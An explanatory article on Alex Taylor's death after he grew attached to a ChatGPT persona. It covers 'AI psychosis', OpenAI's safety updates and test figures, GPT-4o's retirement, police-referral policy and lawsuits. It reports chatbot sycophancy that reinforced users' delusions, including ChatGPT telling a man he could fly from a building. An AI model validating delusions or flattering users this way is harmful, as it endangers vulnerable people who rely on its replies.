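Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 chatbot-linked cases appeared after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The model's sycophancy could explain this, but so could the growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness of the problem over the same period. The study covers one medical centre, and its method of rating cases has not been clinically validated.

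In some cases, a chatbot does seem to have started a psychosis. In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a patient with new-onset psychosis, though they too discuss pre-existing risk factors. Pierre and others at the University of California, San Francisco, plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Nobody has published all three for Taylor.

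### Is "AI psychosis" a separate condition?

Journalists use "AI psychosis" for delusions that begin or grow in long conversations with chatbots. Many psychiatrists object to the name. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", since psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, treat "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label rather than a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, argues that present evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

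Those who doubt that ChatGPT caused Taylor's delusion have a good historical argument. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires. Radio, television and the internet have since appeared in delusions, and psychiatrists didn't need to define a new disease for each. If Taylor had fallen ill in 1975, he might have believed that a television network had murdered someone he loved.

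Unlike a television network, however, a chatbot can write back and agree. It can also have a large effect without causing a new disease. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the chair of psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical centre points out that psychosis often starts when someone with an underlying vulnerability experiences a triggering event, such as taking a strong drug, a romantic breakup or the sudden loss of a loved one. Hudon and Stip use a similar idea, the stress-vulnerability model, in which a more vulnerable person needs less stress to become ill. On this view, Taylor's diagnoses help explain why a chatbot could affect him so badly, and they are not a reason to discount its effect.

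Juliet's "death" could have been a trigger of this sort, since Taylor grieved for her as he would for a person. But he could only grieve because he already believed she was real, so the loss can't have created that belief. It could have turned his attachment to her into a crisis in which he saw others as enemies. No published account describes him threatening anyone before mid-April.

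## What did OpenAI, the authorities and the family do afterwards?

In June 2025, reporters asked OpenAI about cases like Taylor's. The company replied that people were forming bonds with ChatGPT and that the stakes were higher for vulnerable users. In that reply, it did not say what it thought had happened in Taylor's chats. WPTV also asked OpenAI about its users' mental health that month but had not received an answer when its report ran.

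Two public catalogues of AI incidents list the case. The AI Incident Database bases its entry on four press articles, three of them from Futurism. According to the entry, chatbots "allegedly" reinforced delusions and police "reportedly" killed Taylor. The entry also names Microsoft because it covers users of that company's chatbot too, but nothing connects Microsoft to Taylor.

The OECD's entry makes a stronger claim. Its software-generated explanation describes the link between ChatGPT and the death as "direct" in the first sentence, but as "indirect causation" a few sentences later. A notice above the entry tells readers not to report it as the OECD's official view.

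An entry in either catalogue shows that journalists reported a case and that it met the catalogue's definition of an incident. Both catalogues are compiled from press reports, so their entries add no evidence about what caused Taylor's death. The definition can be very broad. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* also applies the label "AI incident" to a case in which OpenAI's monitoring may have prevented a killing. The entries still help researchers find similar cases.

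### What OpenAI changed in ChatGPT

From August 2025, OpenAI announced new measures to address users' distress and delusions. It was working on ways to detect risky behaviour, such as going without sleep, and to guide users towards therapists and trusted contacts, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Sleeplessness can be a symptom of mania and can also trigger it. By October, OpenAI had also started moving sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding users to take breaks in long sessions.

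OpenAI could have introduced the break reminders earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea came out of the company's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which appeared in March 2025, just before Taylor met Juliet. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed until reports emerged of how badly some users had suffered. Even an earlier reminder to take a break would probably not have helped Taylor much, because he was in love with Juliet.

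On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how many users show signs of distress and reported test results for an updated version of GPT-5.

| | Share of weekly users showing signs | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
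| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the shares by about 800 million weekly users, which gives roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, and Taylor would probably have belonged to all three on the day he died.

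These estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. OpenAI compares finding these users to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false cases a week. It could also miss people whose delusions are hard to tell from fiction or religious writing, as Taylor's may have been at first. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because many of these users would have had symptoms without it.

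A reduction of 39 per cent means that for every 100 bad replies GPT-4o gave to the difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 still gave about 61. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of their ratings. The automated scores look much better, but software awarded them according to OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. All these tests used deliberately hard conversations, so they don't measure the error rate in ordinary chats. OpenAI estimates that the update cut undesired replies on mental health by 65 per cent in real traffic.

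In its work on suicide and self-harm, OpenAI also reported that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in long conversations. The company published no equivalent result for delusions. That test would matter more for someone like Taylor, because a persona becomes harder to dislodge as the conversation gets longer.

In one of OpenAI's examples of how ChatGPT should respond, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT answers that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", then suggests a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. The equivalent for Taylor would have been a plain statement that Juliet was a character and that nobody had killed her. In another example, a user prefers chatbots to people. ChatGPT recommends human company, but first says it is "really glad you enjoy talking with me", so even this reply, which is meant to discourage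 attachment, is written as though the chatbot had feelings.

Outside tests support the claim that newer models are better, but they don't confirm OpenAI's percentages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the same MIT lab found the new model significantly improved in simulated mental health crises, though it still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. DelusionEval also found GPT-5.4 far better than GPT-4o, but Shen and colleagues did not consider any version they tested good enough for clinical use. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the weekly estimates without access to its users' conversations.

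### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days of Taylor's death but kept the model for much longer. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then restored it after some paying subscribers said they preferred its style and warmth. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models had improved and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and did not give safety as a reason. OpenAI said developers could still use the model in their own products.

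The retirement probably made ChatGPT safer, given how badly GPT-4o did in DelusionEval. But with hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1 per cent could be several hundred thousand people, and some of them had presumably grown attached to a persona. Although there is no sign that OpenAI did anything to Juliet, it did decide to retire the model behind these users' companions, and it gave them two weeks' notice.

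### When does OpenAI alert the police?

Taylor had written about killing Sam Altman. By the time CADE described OpenAI's policy, the company had confirmed that people may review conversations that threaten serious harm to others, and that it may refer extreme cases to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains the procedure in more detail.

OpenAI's software scans messages and behaviour for signs of violence. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. For users who seem likely to harm only themselves, it relies mainly on crisis messages like the one Taylor received.

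OpenAI's threshold for calling the police came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, in February 2026. Police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had detected and banned her account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

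OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, but would refer the same account under its current rules. Those rules allow that a user may be dangerous without having mentioned a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

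OpenAI had begun these changes several months before the letter, so the shooting did not prompt all of them. After the shooting, the company promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses. It also promised to get better at catching banned users who return, because the Tumbler Ridge suspect had used a second account.

A Florida case that became widely known in August 2026 shows what a referral can lead to. The fullest account, 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), retells in Chinese a report from USA Today. In March, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. He soon described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month.

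In a separate case, OpenAI reported a man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office, which checked on the woman and arrested him. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. He received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. A deputy who read the file said it contained only the man's side of the conversation, whereas the public has mostly seen ChatGPT's side of Taylor's conversations.

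The published reports don't establish whether OpenAI ever reviewed Taylor's account, whether its software flagged his threats, or whether anyone at the company read them before he died. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government when it had detected the shooter's account and why it had not called the police. OpenAI is not known to have given a comparable explanation of Taylor's case.

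It is hard to guess what a reviewer would have decided. Taylor had named a target, but the published excerpts show no weapon, date or travel plan, and he lived across the country from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. This evidence might not have been enough for a referral under the standard OpenAI applied in June 2025. A referral would be more likely under the newer rules.

I can't assume that a referral would have saved him, and neither can anyone else.

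A police visit could have led to treatment or caused the confrontation to happen sooner. A ban would have cut Taylor off from ChatGPT, where he was searching for Juliet, and he might well have seen it as another attack by OpenAI.

In April 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify if they seem to need support. Alex's father, Kent Taylor, could have learned about the threats through such an alert, but only if Alex had already chosen him as a contact and had left the feature on after he became suspicious of the company.

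### Lawsuits and state action

Taylor's family is not known to have sued OpenAI, though other families have. KSL's *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* covers a Canadian mother's lawsuit and reports that the company faced 18 similar cases by June 2026. Florida generally allows two years for a wrongful death claim, so Taylor's family may have until April 2027 to sue.

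If Taylor's family sued, OpenAI would surely argue that his death was too far removed from anything ChatGPT wrote, because police officers killed him. Most of the other families don't face this difficulty.

In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the chats of the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. On 1 June, it became the first state to sue the company. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Altman of deceptive trade practices, negligence and selling a defective product, among other things. It asks for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and a court order against the practices it describes.

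The 83-page complaint does not mention Taylor, although it cites the New York Times article that first connected his death to ChatGPT. The state uses that article only for the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant. ChatGPT told him he would not fall from a 19-storey building if he truly believed he could fly. The complaint also describes cases from Texas, Maine and British Columbia. The lawyers may have left Taylor out because of his earlier diagnoses or the part the police played, but they give no explanation.

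Some of Florida's allegations would fit Taylor's case. The state argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its imitation of emotion lead some users to believe they are talking to a conscious machine. It also alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation instead of months so that it could launch the model a day before a rival from Google. No court has yet tested these claims. The weakest may be that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic to draw people into longer conversations, since the company says the sycophancy was an unintended result of training.

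Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026. It is unclear whether Taylor's death figures in their complaints.

### Kent Taylor's view of AI

Kent Taylor has been in touch with other families whose relatives became caught up in similar conversations. "Technology has to have safety and has to have guardrails," he told WPTV. He does not want people to give up chatbots, and he still thinks ChatGPT can be useful.

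He thinks the danger lies mainly in how some people use it. He said some users only want a recipe for chicken noodle soup, but others are "trying to construct whole new realities, and those people are in danger". But a person can move from the first group to the second, as his son did.

In the days after the shooting, Kent Taylor used AI to write his son's obituary. He wanted to describe how much Alex had cared for other people, but he couldn't write it down. "Every time I thought about him, I would break down," he said.
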